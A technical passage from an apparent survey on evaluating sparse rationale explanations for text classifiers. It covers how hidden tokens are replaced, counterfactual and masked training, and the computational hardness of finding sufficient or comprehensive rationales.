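In real networks the effect of a word depends on its neighbours, so even the simpler replacements can give different results. Deleting "but mostly routine" leaves "an intermittently pleasing effort", a fluent and fairly positive phrase. Masking those words instead leaves a gap after "pleasing", and the classifier may respond to the gap. Comparing two sufficiency scores therefore requires knowing how each was produced. DeYoung and colleagues deleted tokens, while Hase and colleagues blocked attention in their searches,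 so their scores on a shared dataset measure different things.

### Classifiers reached only through text

Someone who can only send text to a model cannot zero its vectors or block its attention. They can hide words only by deleting them, typing a visible placeholder in their place, or substituting other words.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, replaced hidden words with [REDACTED] because deleting them can leave ungrammatical text. They stated in the prompt that the paragraph might contain redacted words, and they allowed "unknown" as an answer. Mentioning the redaction barely changed the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, an open model on which they tried several wordings. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same placeholder for the same reason.

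Madsen and colleagues also consider confidence-based metrics impractical with a closed interface, so they check only whether the model can still give its answer. A search can use that check, but v is then 1 if the label survives and 0 if it does not. A subset that narrowly fails gets the same score as a hopeless one, so the score can't guide the search from one failing subset to a better one.

Substituting other words avoids strange-looking inputs. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill the gaps without changing the visible words. They generated 20 texts per explanation and fitted a linear model to the classifier's outputs, as LIME does. They told Claude to preserve the predicted label in half the texts and change it in the other half. The fillings are fluent, but they do not estimate the average in the formula above, because the instructions bias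 them toward or away from the predicted label.

On 50 film reviews, the resulting scores matched human markings slightly better than integrated gradients did (0.681 against 0.665, where 1 is a perfect ranking). This comparison measured plausibility, so it does not show whether fluent fillings give a more faithful account of the classifier.

### The argument from expectations

Most replacement functions produce texts unlike anything in the training data. Researchers had worried about this for years, usually on the general principle that a model's outputs are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Hase and colleagues give a more specific argument, which has four steps:

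1. People expect an explanation of a prediction to reflect what the classifier learned from its data.
2. Partly hidden texts are out-of-distribution, so the data taught the classifier little or nothing about them.
3. Its outputs on these texts therefore depend heavily on the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of the training examples, and on its prior, the leanings that come from the network's design and training settings.
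4. Rationales and their scores rest on those outputs, so they convey something other than what people expect.

They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for an explanation that communicates a different kind of information than people think it does.

In their example, BERT is trained to classify single words as positive or negative from a sentiment dictionary, and its predictions are then explained using the mask token. Hiding the only word leaves just the mask token, so every explanation depends on the classifier's output for that token. The dictionary doesn't contain the mask token, and training never determined what the output should be.

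A word's comprehensiveness depends on how the classifier scores the mask token. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different seeds, treat every word in the dictionary identically. Both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative and "lovely" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first copy gives the mask token a 0.5 probability of being negative, each word has a comprehensiveness of 0.45. If the second copy gives it 0.9, "dreadful" scores 0.05 and "lovely" scores 0.85.

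Hooker and colleagues made an older version of this complaint in 2019. They argued that when performance falls on altered inputs, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the shift in distribution caused the drop. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained classifier, replacing the words clearly caused the drop in confidence. If those inputs had been in-distribution, the training data would have been different, and so would the classifier.

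The reply is correct but incomplete. Replacing a word both removes it and adds something else, and either change could have lowered the classifier's confidence. Trying several replacements for the same words partly separates the two effects.

The first premise is a claim about people, which Hase and colleagues support by citing how these explanations are usually described, without a survey. A reader who wanted to know only how this particular network responds to mask tokens would not be misled. The third premise is well founded in general, since the seed affects neural networks even on familiar inputs, but Hase and colleagues leave the size of its effect on explanations to later work.

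### How much the replacement matters in practice

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements disturb a classifier least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a closely related encoder, with ten random seeds each on SNLI and SST-2. They hid 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They hid the same tokens under each replacement, so the choice of tokens could not explain a gap in accuracy between two replacements.

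Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens worked best. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points for BERT on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2. For RoBERTa, the margins reached 5.48 points on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2. BERT did up to 10.45 points worse on SST-2 with zeroed embeddings than with mask tokens.

Averaging over proposed words is the most principled option in theory, but it often did more than 10 points worse than the best method. Part of that gap may come from the set-up. For the other four replacements, Hase and colleagues drew ten random selections of hidden tokens per text and took the majority prediction. Averaging was so slow that they used only one selection, and a majority of ten predictions will usually be more accurate than a single prediction. The result is a good reason to avoid averaging because of its computing time, but weaker evidence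 that its inputs are the least natural.

### Counterfactual training

Choosing a better replacement reduces the problem without removing it. Hase and colleagues therefore change the classifier, by a procedure they call counterfactual training. For each batch of training texts:

1. Copy every text in the batch.
2. For each copy, pick at random whether to keep 5, 10, 20 or 50% of its tokens, and pick at random which ones.
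3. Hide the rest with the replacement function that the explanations will use.
4. Train on the originals and the copies together, giving each copy the label of its original.

Hase and colleagues defend the last step, even though it leaves the label positive on a copy of "not bad" that shows only "bad". They argue that the classifier can detect that something is missing. Across many examples, its best prediction is the probability of each label given the visible words.

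That target is close to the average over fillings in the earlier formula. A network trained on incomplete texts can approximate this average in one forward pass instead of many. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) independently reached the same remedy for language models in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, and they describe its purpose in the same way.

In tests with BERT on SNLI, this training raised accuracy on partly hidden texts by as much as 22.9 points and removed almost all the differences between replacement functions. Hase and colleagues left averaging out of this test because training with it would have taken too much computation. On complete texts, accuracy fell by about 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The largest loss was 1.46 points, on Evidence Inference, and there was no loss on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset.

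However, the rationales' scores often got worse. The table gives results in percentage points for random search, which tries random subsets and keeps the best. MultiRC is a set of reading-comprehension questions.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard training | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, standard training | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
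| SNLI | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness, where higher is better, fell on every dataset, including by 24.16 points on BoolQ. Sufficiency, where lower is better, rose by 16.92 points on SNLI and changed much less elsewhere.

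### Why an easier search can be a bad sign

Hase and colleagues argue that standard classifiers' good scores are partly due to erratic behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, where it is easier to find some subset that sends the confidence to 1 or 0. They therefore don't take these scores as evidence that counterfactual training makes a classifier harder to explain.

Search makes this worse because it selects extreme values. Suppose each partly hidden text adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the confidence. A single subset chosen in advance has an expected error of zero, but the largest error among 1,000 subsets averages about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.16. A search that keeps the best of 1,000 subsets therefore tends to favour those with large errors, and a more thorough search will find larger ones.

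Vafa and colleagues tested models on a task where the correct confidence is known. They trained the models on strings of 17 random binary digits, each followed by its majority digit. If only three digits are visible and all are 1, the probability that 1 is the majority digit is 79%. Models trained only on complete strings did not account for this uncertainty, while models also trained on incomplete strings predicted probabilities close to the correct ones.

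*Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a classifier that predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient had a long stay. LIME generated 500 randomly masked versions of one invented summary, and the classifier still predicted "long stay" with confidence above 0.75 for 86 of them, even though the masking had left them nonsensical.

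Some of the fall in comprehensiveness may nevertheless be real. A network trained on incomplete texts learns to use whatever evidence is left, much as the "or" classifier of the previous section gives its full score when either word in a pair is present. Hiding the rationale then lowers its output less, so the lower comprehensiveness is accurate. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the removal of erratic outputs. Either way, it would be a mistake to prefer the standard classifier because its rationales score better.

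### What the remedy leaves unsolved

Counterfactual training requires access to retrain the model, so users of a closed model cannot apply it. If a company has already deployed a standard classifier, explanations of a retrained copy describe that copy rather than the deployed classifier.

It also trains on random subsets, while a search looks for unusual ones. Matching the two exactly would mean running the search during training, which could multiply the forward passes by up to 1,000. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last round of training. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of standard classifiers, which suggested to them that these networks were less robust than those trained on random subsets.

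Another, simpler mismatch is that the training copies show only 5 to 50% of their tokens. This range suits sufficiency, but comprehensiveness needs values of v for texts with 50 to 95% of their tokens visible, and the procedure presents such texts only at the 50% level.

Madsen and colleagues close this gap with masked fine-tuning. They leave half the texts in each batch complete and mask each of the others at its own random rate between 0 and 100%. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete texts. However, training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and it sometimes failed to converge on one kind of artificial task.

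They then checked the result in two ways. With every token masked, a classifier can use only the length of the text, and it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. It did worse than that after ordinary fine-tuning but met the mark after masked fine-tuning. They also compared the network's internal vectors on texts masked according to various explanations with its vectors on randomly masked validation texts. The vectors consistently showed no sign of a shift in a statistical test only after masked fine-tuning, though such a test cannot prove that there is none.

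### Hiding part of a word

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the input less severely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, hide a random part of each token's embedding. If a token has an importance score a between 0 and 1, their soft sufficiency test keeps each number in its embedding with probability a and sets the others to zero. Their soft comprehensiveness test keeps each number with probability 1 − a. The first test therefore keeps most of an important word's embedding, while the second removes most of it.

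Soft masking uses information that the ordinary metrics discard, so it can give different scores to rationales that those metrics score the same. This can happen with two-word rationales when two scoring methods both choose "like" and "movie" as the top two words but rank them in a different order.

Zhao and Aletras tested how often each metric scores a real explanation above a random one, across four datasets and five scoring methods. From the ordinary to the soft versions, the rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Both gains are clear, but they start below the 0.5 that a coin toss would score. Ties may explain some of the shortfall, because the metrics turn negative differences into zero and the formula counts a tie as a failure. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports both versions, on the grounds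 that removing whole tokens can give inaccurate measurements.

Soft masking is less useful when the search is for a set of words. Each token is either in the rationale or not, so its score is 1 or 0, and with those scores soft masking just zeroes the whole embedding of every hidden token. To benefit from soft masking, a search would have to choose a weight for each of the n tokens instead of choosing k words, and the result would no longer be a short list.

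### Large language models

Recent work on language models has not settled on a replacement. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every masking method has a weakness, and uses a mask token's embedding as the substitute. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to the chosen tokens, which make up at most 20% of the input.

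Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how improbable the altered texts are under the model. They used two versions of the small language model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one trained to follow instructions. They hid between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews.

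For the instruction-following version, inserting a mask token or an unknown-word token pushed at least 93% of the reviews past that threshold. Blocking attention did so for 63 to 81%, and deletion for 20 to 81%, depending on which method had chosen the tokens. For BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, mask tokens were among the best options, probably because those encoders learned the mask token in pretraining, while Gemma learned to predict the next word. The ranking of explanation methods also changed with the replacement, so switching replacements could reverse a comparison between methods.

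For the fine-tuned version, the share never exceeded 2.3%. This low rate may mean that the detector has stopped working, since Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes the general knowledge of language a model needs to detect odd text. The rate is also weak evidence that the class probabilities are sensible.

Their solution is to have a second model rewrite the chosen words fluently, which kept the share at 11% or less for both versions. But the rewrite targets a different label, as in half of the texts of Mihaila and colleagues, so the procedure measures how few words must change to reverse a prediction. This is useful, but it is neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness.

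Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the network's output without changing the text or the network. They observe that hiding features pushes predictions towards particular classes. If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews negative but 90% of half-hidden ones, lost information alone doesn't explain the difference. Their correction multiplies the network's logits, its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, by a matrix and adds a constant to each. They fit the matrix and constants so that the corrected prediction on a partly hidden input matches the original prediction on the complete one, preferably with a separate fit for each share of hidden features.

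This step takes little compute, and on medical data it often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. The data included exam questions given to Llama-3.1-8B with hidden words replaced by the string UNKWORDS. The step requires the logits, which some commercial interfaces don't provide.

However, the correction may have little effect on which k-sparse rationale the search selects. All candidates of size k hide the same share of the text, so they all receive the same correction. With two classes, if the correction only rescales the difference between the two logits by a positive factor and shifts it, the subset with the highest confidence before the correction still has the highest afterwards. The search then returns the same words, though their reported sufficiency is more trustworthy.

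## Why exhaustive search becomes impossible

The surest way to find the best rationale is to try every set of k tokens and keep the one with the best score. A text of n tokens has C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sets, and scoring each one takes one forward pass. The number of passes is the same for sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Counting the subsets

The times in this table assume a classifier that completes 1,000 forward passes a second.

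| Tokens (n) | Budget (k) | Subsets | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 276 | 0.3 seconds |
| 24 | 3 | 2,024 | 2 seconds |
| 24 | 5 | 42,504 | 43 seconds |
| 24 | 12 | 2,704,156 | 45 minutes |
| 120 | 3 | 280,840 | 5 minutes |
| 120 | 12 | 1.05 × 10¹⁶ | 330,000 years |
| 774 | 39 | 8.5 × 10⁶⁵ | 3 × 10⁵⁵ years |

The last row describes the average film review in the benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, with a budget of 5%. Exhaustive search is impractical even for shorter texts. The row above describes a single paragraph with a budget of 10%, for which trying every subset would cost about $84 billion at the $8 per million requests that Valdes Gonzalez estimated for BERT.

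Faster hardware doesn't help much. A machine a million times faster would finish the 120-token search in four months. If the text doubled to 240 tokens and the budget doubled to 24, the same machine would need about 20 quadrillion years.

Hase and colleagues typically allowed each method 1,000 forward passes, which is enough to try every pair of tokens in a text of up to 45 tokens, or every set of three in a text of up to 19.

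### Fixed budgets and percentage budgets

For fixed k, the number of subsets is at most nᵏ/k!, a polynomial in n. With k = 3, doubling the length of a text multiplies the count by about eight. Trying every set of three tokens in a 774-token review takes 77 million forward passes, or 21 hours, which is very slow for one explanation but possible.

If the budget is a percentage of the text, the number of selected tokens k grows with the text length n, and the number of possible subsets grows exponentially. At 10%, adding ten tokens to a text of about 120 tokens multiplies the number of subsets by about 25.

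A fixed budget, however, makes exhaustive search practical only if the budget is very small. Calling the search polynomial can mislead, because the polynomial has degree 12 when k = 12, and the search that takes 330,000 years is an example of this case.

### Running the classifier and reading its weights

For some classifiers, a person who can only run the model has no alternative to trying the subsets. Suppose v is 0.9 for one set of 12 tokens and 0.5 for every other set of 12, and that for sets of any other size v depends only on the size. Each failed attempt rules out one set and gives no information about which of the remaining sets is the exception. Any method that uses only forward passes will therefore try half the sets of 12 on average before it finds the right one. This follows from counting and doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

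A developer who can read the network's weights may do much better. If the developer can see from the weights that the classifier is additive, for example, sorting them gives the best rationale without any search. This raises the question of whether an algorithm could read any network and find its best rationale without checking an enormous number of candidates. Computer scientists have a standard way to argue that no such algorithm exists.

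### NP-hardness and a shared yes-or-no question

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of its input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and such a translation is called a reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. No such algorithm exists if P and NP differ, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete.

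Complexity theory is easiest to apply to yes-or-no questions, so we restate the search for a rationale as one. Given a classifier, a text, a replacement function, a budget k and a threshold τ, is there a set S of at most k tokens with v(S) ≥ τ?

We can answer this question by solving either form of the search. If we know the best set of each size up to k, we can check whether any of their values reaches τ. If we know the smallest set that reaches τ, we can check whether its size is at most k. So if the question is NP-hard, both searches are at least as hard.

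Posing the problem as a yes-or-no question also loses very little, because a fast method for answering it could be used to find both the best achievable confidence and a rationale. Halving the possible range of τ with each question would find the best confidence to within 0.001 in ten questions. To find the rationale, one could hide each token in turn and repeat the question. If the answer is still yes, the token stays hidden. Otherwise, it becomes visible again and belongs to the rationale. After one question per token, the visible tokens form a set that reaches the threshold.

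The comprehensiveness version of the question uses w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S) instead of v(S). With a single fixed replacement function, checking a proposed set takes one forward pass for v(S) and two for w(S), so both versions are in NP.

### A classifier for which sufficiency is hard

To prove that the question is NP-hard, it is enough to translate one known NP-hard problem into a question about rationales. Two classic graph problems work well. A graph is a set of points with links between some pairs of them, and here each point is a word of the text.

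A set of points dominates a graph if every point is in the set or linked to a point in it. Deciding whether k points can dominate a given graph is NP-complete. Suppose each word of a text represents a point in the graph, and a classifier outputs v(T) = 1 if the visible words T dominate the graph and 0 if they don't. The classifier outputs 1 for the whole text, and a rationale of k words keeps that output exactly when those words dominate the graph. An algorithm that could always find the most sufficient rationale of k words would therefore solve the dominating-set problem.

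This classifier is a small neural network. It has one hidden unit per word, which computes

max(0, 1 − the number of visible words among this word and those linked to it).

Each word has a unit that outputs 1 if the word and all its neighbours in the graph are hidden, and 0 otherwise. The classifier outputs 1 if all the units output 0. Building the network from the graph takes polynomial time, as the reduction requires.

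The smallest comprehensive rationale is easy to find for the same classifier. Hiding a rationale changes the output only if the rationale contains some word and every word linked to it, because hiding them all leaves that word undominated. There are only n such groups, one for each word, and the smallest group is the smallest rationale that works.

### A classifier for which comprehensiveness is hard

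A second classifier outputs 1 if both ends of at least one link are visible. It needs one hidden unit per link, which computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are each 1 if the word at that end is visible and 0 otherwise. Finding a sufficient rationale is now trivial, since the two ends of any link are enough.

To reduce the output to 0, however, a rationale must include at least one end of every link, so that no link has both ends visible once the rationale is hidden. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover. Deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of size k is NP-complete, so finding the most comprehensive rationale for this classifier is NP-hard.

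A six-word text with a link between each word and the next shows the difference:

| Classifier outputs 1 when | Smallest set to keep | Smallest set to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Every word is visible or has a visible neighbour | {2, 5} | {1, 2} |
| Two linked words are both visible | {1, 2} | {2, 4, 6} |

The search is hard on graphs with many tangled links. A simple row of words is easier because an algorithm can work through it from left to right.

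Despite these two examples, neither objective is harder in general, because replacing v with w turns one problem into the other, as an earlier section explained. The dual of the second classifier outputs 1 if the visible words include at least one end of every link. For that classifier, sufficiency is hard and comprehensiveness is easy.

With a small budget k, though, vertex cover appears easier than dominating set. At least one end of every link must be in the cover, so a search can take any link with neither end chosen, try each end in turn, and repeat until the budget runs out. For k = 12, this gives at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations regardless of the text's length, compared with about 10¹⁶ subsets of 12 words in a 120-word text. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) contrasts vertex cover with the problem of finding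 k points that are all linked to one another. Researchers expect no comparable shortcut for that problem or for dominating set.

### Minimum and minimal rationales

"Smallest sufficient set" can mean either a minimum set or a minimal set. A minimum set has the fewest tokens of any set that reaches the threshold. A minimal set reaches the threshold but falls below it if any of its tokens are removed. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can have more tokens than a minimum one.

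In the six-word example, {1, 3, 5} is a minimal dominating set because it would no longer dominate the row if any of its words were removed. It is not the smallest, since {2, 5} also dominates the row. A minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a text has 100 words and one of them is linked to each of the other 99, with no other links. That word alone dominates the graph. The other 99 words also form a minimal dominating set, because any word removed from the set would have no visible neighbour.

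For a monotone value function, deleting tokens one at a time until no more can be deleted is a quick way to find a minimal set. Without monotonicity, even this weaker goal is NP-hard. Bassan and colleagues prove this in a 2026 paper by a reduction from satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true.

Their construction gives the text one token per variable and treats a variable as true if its token is visible. The classifier outputs 1 in two situations: when the formula is true, and when every token is visible. The whole text therefore always gets a 1. First check whether the formula is true when every variable is true, since in that case the problem is already solved. If it isn't, there are two possibilities:

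- If some other choice makes the formula true, the tokens for its true variables are sufficient on their own, so the whole text is not a minimal set.
- If no choice makes the formula true, every smaller set gets a 0, and the whole text is the only sufficient set.

An algorithm that found any minimal set would settle the matter, because it would return the whole text only in the second case.

### Three strengths of sufficiency

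So far a hidden token has had one fixed replacement. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, distinguish this from two other versions of sufficiency. All three concern whether the predicted label survives, rather than how much confidence remains:

- Under a fixed replacement, the label must survive when, say, a mask token stands in every hidden position.
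- On average, the label must survive with at least a chosen probability when the hidden values come from some distribution, such as a language model's proposals.
- For every replacement, the label must survive without exception, as with the sufficient reasons introduced earlier.

If the rationale for "The acting is superb" is "superb", a classifier will probably still predict positive when the other words are masked, or replaced with most of the words a language model would propose. But "superb" is not a sufficient reason if the other words can be changed to give "Nothing here seems superb". Ruling out every such replacement may require keeping most of the sentence, so sufficient reasons tend to be long. Bassan and colleagues also consider a milder version, which allows only replacements close to the original values.

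A set of inputs can pass the average test but fail the fixed one. In an example from the 2026 paper, a classifier reads three inputs, each 0 or 1, and predicts 1 if the third input and at least one of the first two are 1. In the original, all three are 1. If only the third is kept and the others are set at random, the prediction stays 1 three-quarters of the time, but if the others are set to 0, the prediction changes to 0.

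### How the difficulty depends on the classifier

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard it is to find sufficient reasons for three kinds of classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1. A perceptron is an additive classifier that predicts 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A decision tree checks one input at a time, and each result determines which input it checks next. The third kind is an ordinary layered neural network whose hidden units compute max(0, x).

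| Task | Perceptron | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum sufficient reason | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the fewest inputs to change to flip the prediction | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Count the replacements that give a prediction of 1 | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete |

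For a perceptron, we can again find the minimum sufficient reason by sorting the inputs by importance. An input's importance is the amount by which changing it would lower the score for the current prediction. The k most important inputs are the best k to keep, so checking them is enough to tell whether any k inputs form a sufficient reason.

The result for decision trees is more surprising because they have a reputation for being easy to interpret. Barceló and colleagues prove, by a more intricate reduction from dominating sets, that choosing the set is hard, even though any one set can be checked quickly by following every branch compatible with the visible inputs.

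The difficulty disappears when hidden tokens have a fixed replacement. Each path through the tree then requires certain tokens to be visible and others to be hidden, and some paths are impossible. An algorithm can check the possible paths that end in the original prediction and choose the one that requires the fewest visible tokens.

For a neural network, even checking whether one set is a sufficient reason is hard. A single replacement that changes the label quickly proves that the set is not sufficient, but there may be no quick proof that it is. Problems whose "no" answers have quick proofs make up the class coNP. Finding the minimum sufficient reason also requires determining whether there exists a small set that keeps the label the same for every replacement. This "exists, then for every" pattern is typical of Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and that researchers believe is larger. Even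 a machine that solved NP problems instantly would leave an NP-type search that used the machine along the way.

Flipping a prediction is closer to comprehensiveness, except that the person changing the inputs may pick their new values. Barceló and colleagues prove that this task is hard for neural networks by reducing vertex cover to it. All their hardness results for neural networks hold even with a small, fixed number of layers, but depth matters in a finer analysis that treats k as small. There, they show that for networks whose weights have few digits, flipping is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming a standard but unproven kind of conjecture about complexity classes.

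The 2025 paper by Bassan and colleagues extends the results for neural networks to inputs not limited to 0 and 1, and covers all three strengths of sufficiency. Finding a minimum set is NP-complete if the set must be sufficient for one fixed replacement, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it must be sufficient for every replacement. It is NP^PP-hard if the set must be sufficient on average. Problems in NP^PP combine an NP-type search with repeated checks of whether a probability exceeds a threshold.

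The result for averages and the table's last row apply only to exact probabilities, so they are less restrictive in practice than they sound. Sampling can estimate the probability that a label stays the same, and 1,000 random replacements give a standard error of at most 0.016. Choosing among the subsets remains hard, even though evaluating each one approximately is feasible and just takes a lot of computation.

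The result for a fixed replacement is the most relevant to k-sparse rationales, since most searches compute v with a fixed replacement. Even in this case, the mildest of the three, the problem is NP-complete.

### Settling for a nearly smallest rationale

A user might accept a rationale somewhat larger than the minimum. An approximation algorithm with factor r always returns a set at most r times as large as the smallest one. The whole text is always sufficient, so returning all n tokens achieves a factor of n without any search, provided at least one token is needed.

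Bassan and colleagues (2025) state that, for neural networks, even approximating the smallest rationale is hard. For every ε > 0, approximating its size within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for sufficient reasons, and within n^(1 − ε) is NP-hard for the average and fixed-replacement versions. In those last two cases, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result much better than returning the whole text. The appendix restates the theorem with a weaker exponent, 1/2 − ε, for these two cases, although its individual lemmas give 1 − ε.

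For a fixed replacement, the printed proof doesn't establish either exponent. It starts from the problem of finding the largest clique in a graph, which is known to be hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1 − ε). A clique is a group of points that are all linked to one another. In the classifier built from the graph, the tokens outside a clique form a sufficient set, so the smallest sufficient set does correspond to the largest clique.

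However, the approximation factor does not carry over from cliques to sufficient sets. Suppose there are 100 tokens and the largest clique has 10 points. The smallest sufficient set then has 90 tokens. Keeping all 100 gives a set only 11% larger, even though it corresponds to an empty clique.

The sufficient sets in this construction are the vertex covers of another graph, which links exactly the pairs that the first one does not. A simple algorithm finds a vertex cover at most twice the minimum size by repeatedly picking a link with neither end chosen and adding both ends. The bound holds because every cover must include at least one end of each picked link.

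The stronger bound still holds, and a small change to the SAT construction above proves it. The change adds padding tokens that have no effect on the formula, and makes the classifier output 1 if the formula is true or if every token, including the padding, is visible. With 20 variables and 380 padding tokens, a formula that can be made true has a sufficient set of at most 20 tokens. Otherwise, only the whole text of 400 tokens is sufficient. An algorithm with an approximation factor below 20, the square root of 400, would distinguish these cases and so solve SAT. With 7,980 padding tokens, a factor below 400 would be enough. Making the text length a larger power of the number of variables brings the exponent in the bound as close to 1 as desired, while the construction remains polynomial.

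### Approximation for a single prediction

Bassan and colleagues (2026) make the even stronger claim that, unless P = NP, no bounded approximation exists for the smallest sufficient set for a single prediction, or for the smallest set that changes the prediction when hidden. They claim this holds even if the replacement values come from a dataset with only one entry.

In the proofs, that one entry is an all-zero input, so averaging over the dataset amounts to replacing every hidden token with a fixed value, zero. The one-sample case is therefore the same problem as in the 2025 paper, and the two claims can be compared directly.

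For sufficiency, "no bounded approximation" can safely be read to mean that no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even n^(1 − ε), as the padded SAT construction confirms. The phrase can't be literally true, because returning the whole text always achieves a factor of n.

There may be no set of tokens whose hiding changes the prediction, and deciding whether one exists is already NP-hard. This is because a classifier can compute a logical formula that is false when every variable is true. Hiding a set of tokens makes their variables false, so some set changes the prediction exactly when the formula can be made true. An algorithm with any guarantee, however weak, has to find such a set whenever one exists, so it would also solve this NP-hard problem.

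The dominating-set classifier, whose output is always 0 or 1, shows that the fixed-budget search has a similar problem. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed a k-word rationale with at least 1% of the best possible confidence. Whenever k words could dominate the graph, it would have to return a set with an output above 0, and the only such sets are dominating sets. Guaranteeing even 1% is therefore as hard as finding the optimum. Proving a guarantee for a fast search requires a further assumption about v, such as submodularity.

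Bassan and colleagues find good guarantees for a different task, choosing one set of features that explains a classifier's behaviour across a whole dataset. Averaging over all the inputs gives the value function a regularity that it lacks for a single prediction. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm finds a set that changes enough predictions when hidden. This set is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

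This helps only a little with text. A set of token positions has no stable meaning across a dataset, since the fifth word of one review is unrelated to the fifth word of another. The features could be vocabulary words instead, but words in real sentences are far from independent, and the result would still not explain why the classifier made a particular prediction.

### After the exponential time hypothesis

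If P and NP differ, NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms, but it does not determine how much slower the best algorithm must be. For sharper estimates, researchers often relied on the exponential time hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that solving a SAT problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The usual version concerns 3-SAT, in which each condition in the formula involves at most three variables.

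OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Fortnow and Gasarch, on their blog *Computational Complexity*, called this the week's big news. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which grows more slowly than exp(cn) for every constant c > 0 but faster than any polynomial.

Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support. One of them ruled out any algorithm that finds a dominating set of k points in time n^o(k), meaning with an exponent that grows more slowly than k. This was a reason to think that trying all subsets of size k was close to the best possible approach for the hardest classifiers. Such bounds may still be correct, but they now need another argument.

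The NP-hardness results still hold, because a reduction translates one problem into another and doesn't depend on how long either takes to solve. P versus NP also remains open. The counting argument about the single exceptional subset is unaffected because it doesn't rely on any hypothesis.

The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has no practical effect on the search for rationales. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings of the refutation's algorithm that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

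### Worst cases and trained classifiers

A hardness theorem means that no fast algorithm works for every classifier and every text. The proofs build classifiers around difficult graph and formula problems, such as recognising dominating sets, which sentiment classifiers are not trained to solve. If most words in a review contribute almost independently, and only a few pairs such as "not bad" interact strongly, the best rationale may be easy to find. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case, and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard a classifier is to interpret in practice. Bassan and colleagues likewise note in their 2025 paper that the limits do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics, methods that usually work well but offer no guarantee.

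The theorems don't show that finding sparse rationales is hard for trained classifiers, but nothing shows that it is easy. BERT has many layers in which any token can affect any other, so the assumption that token effects simply add up may be badly wrong for long texts.

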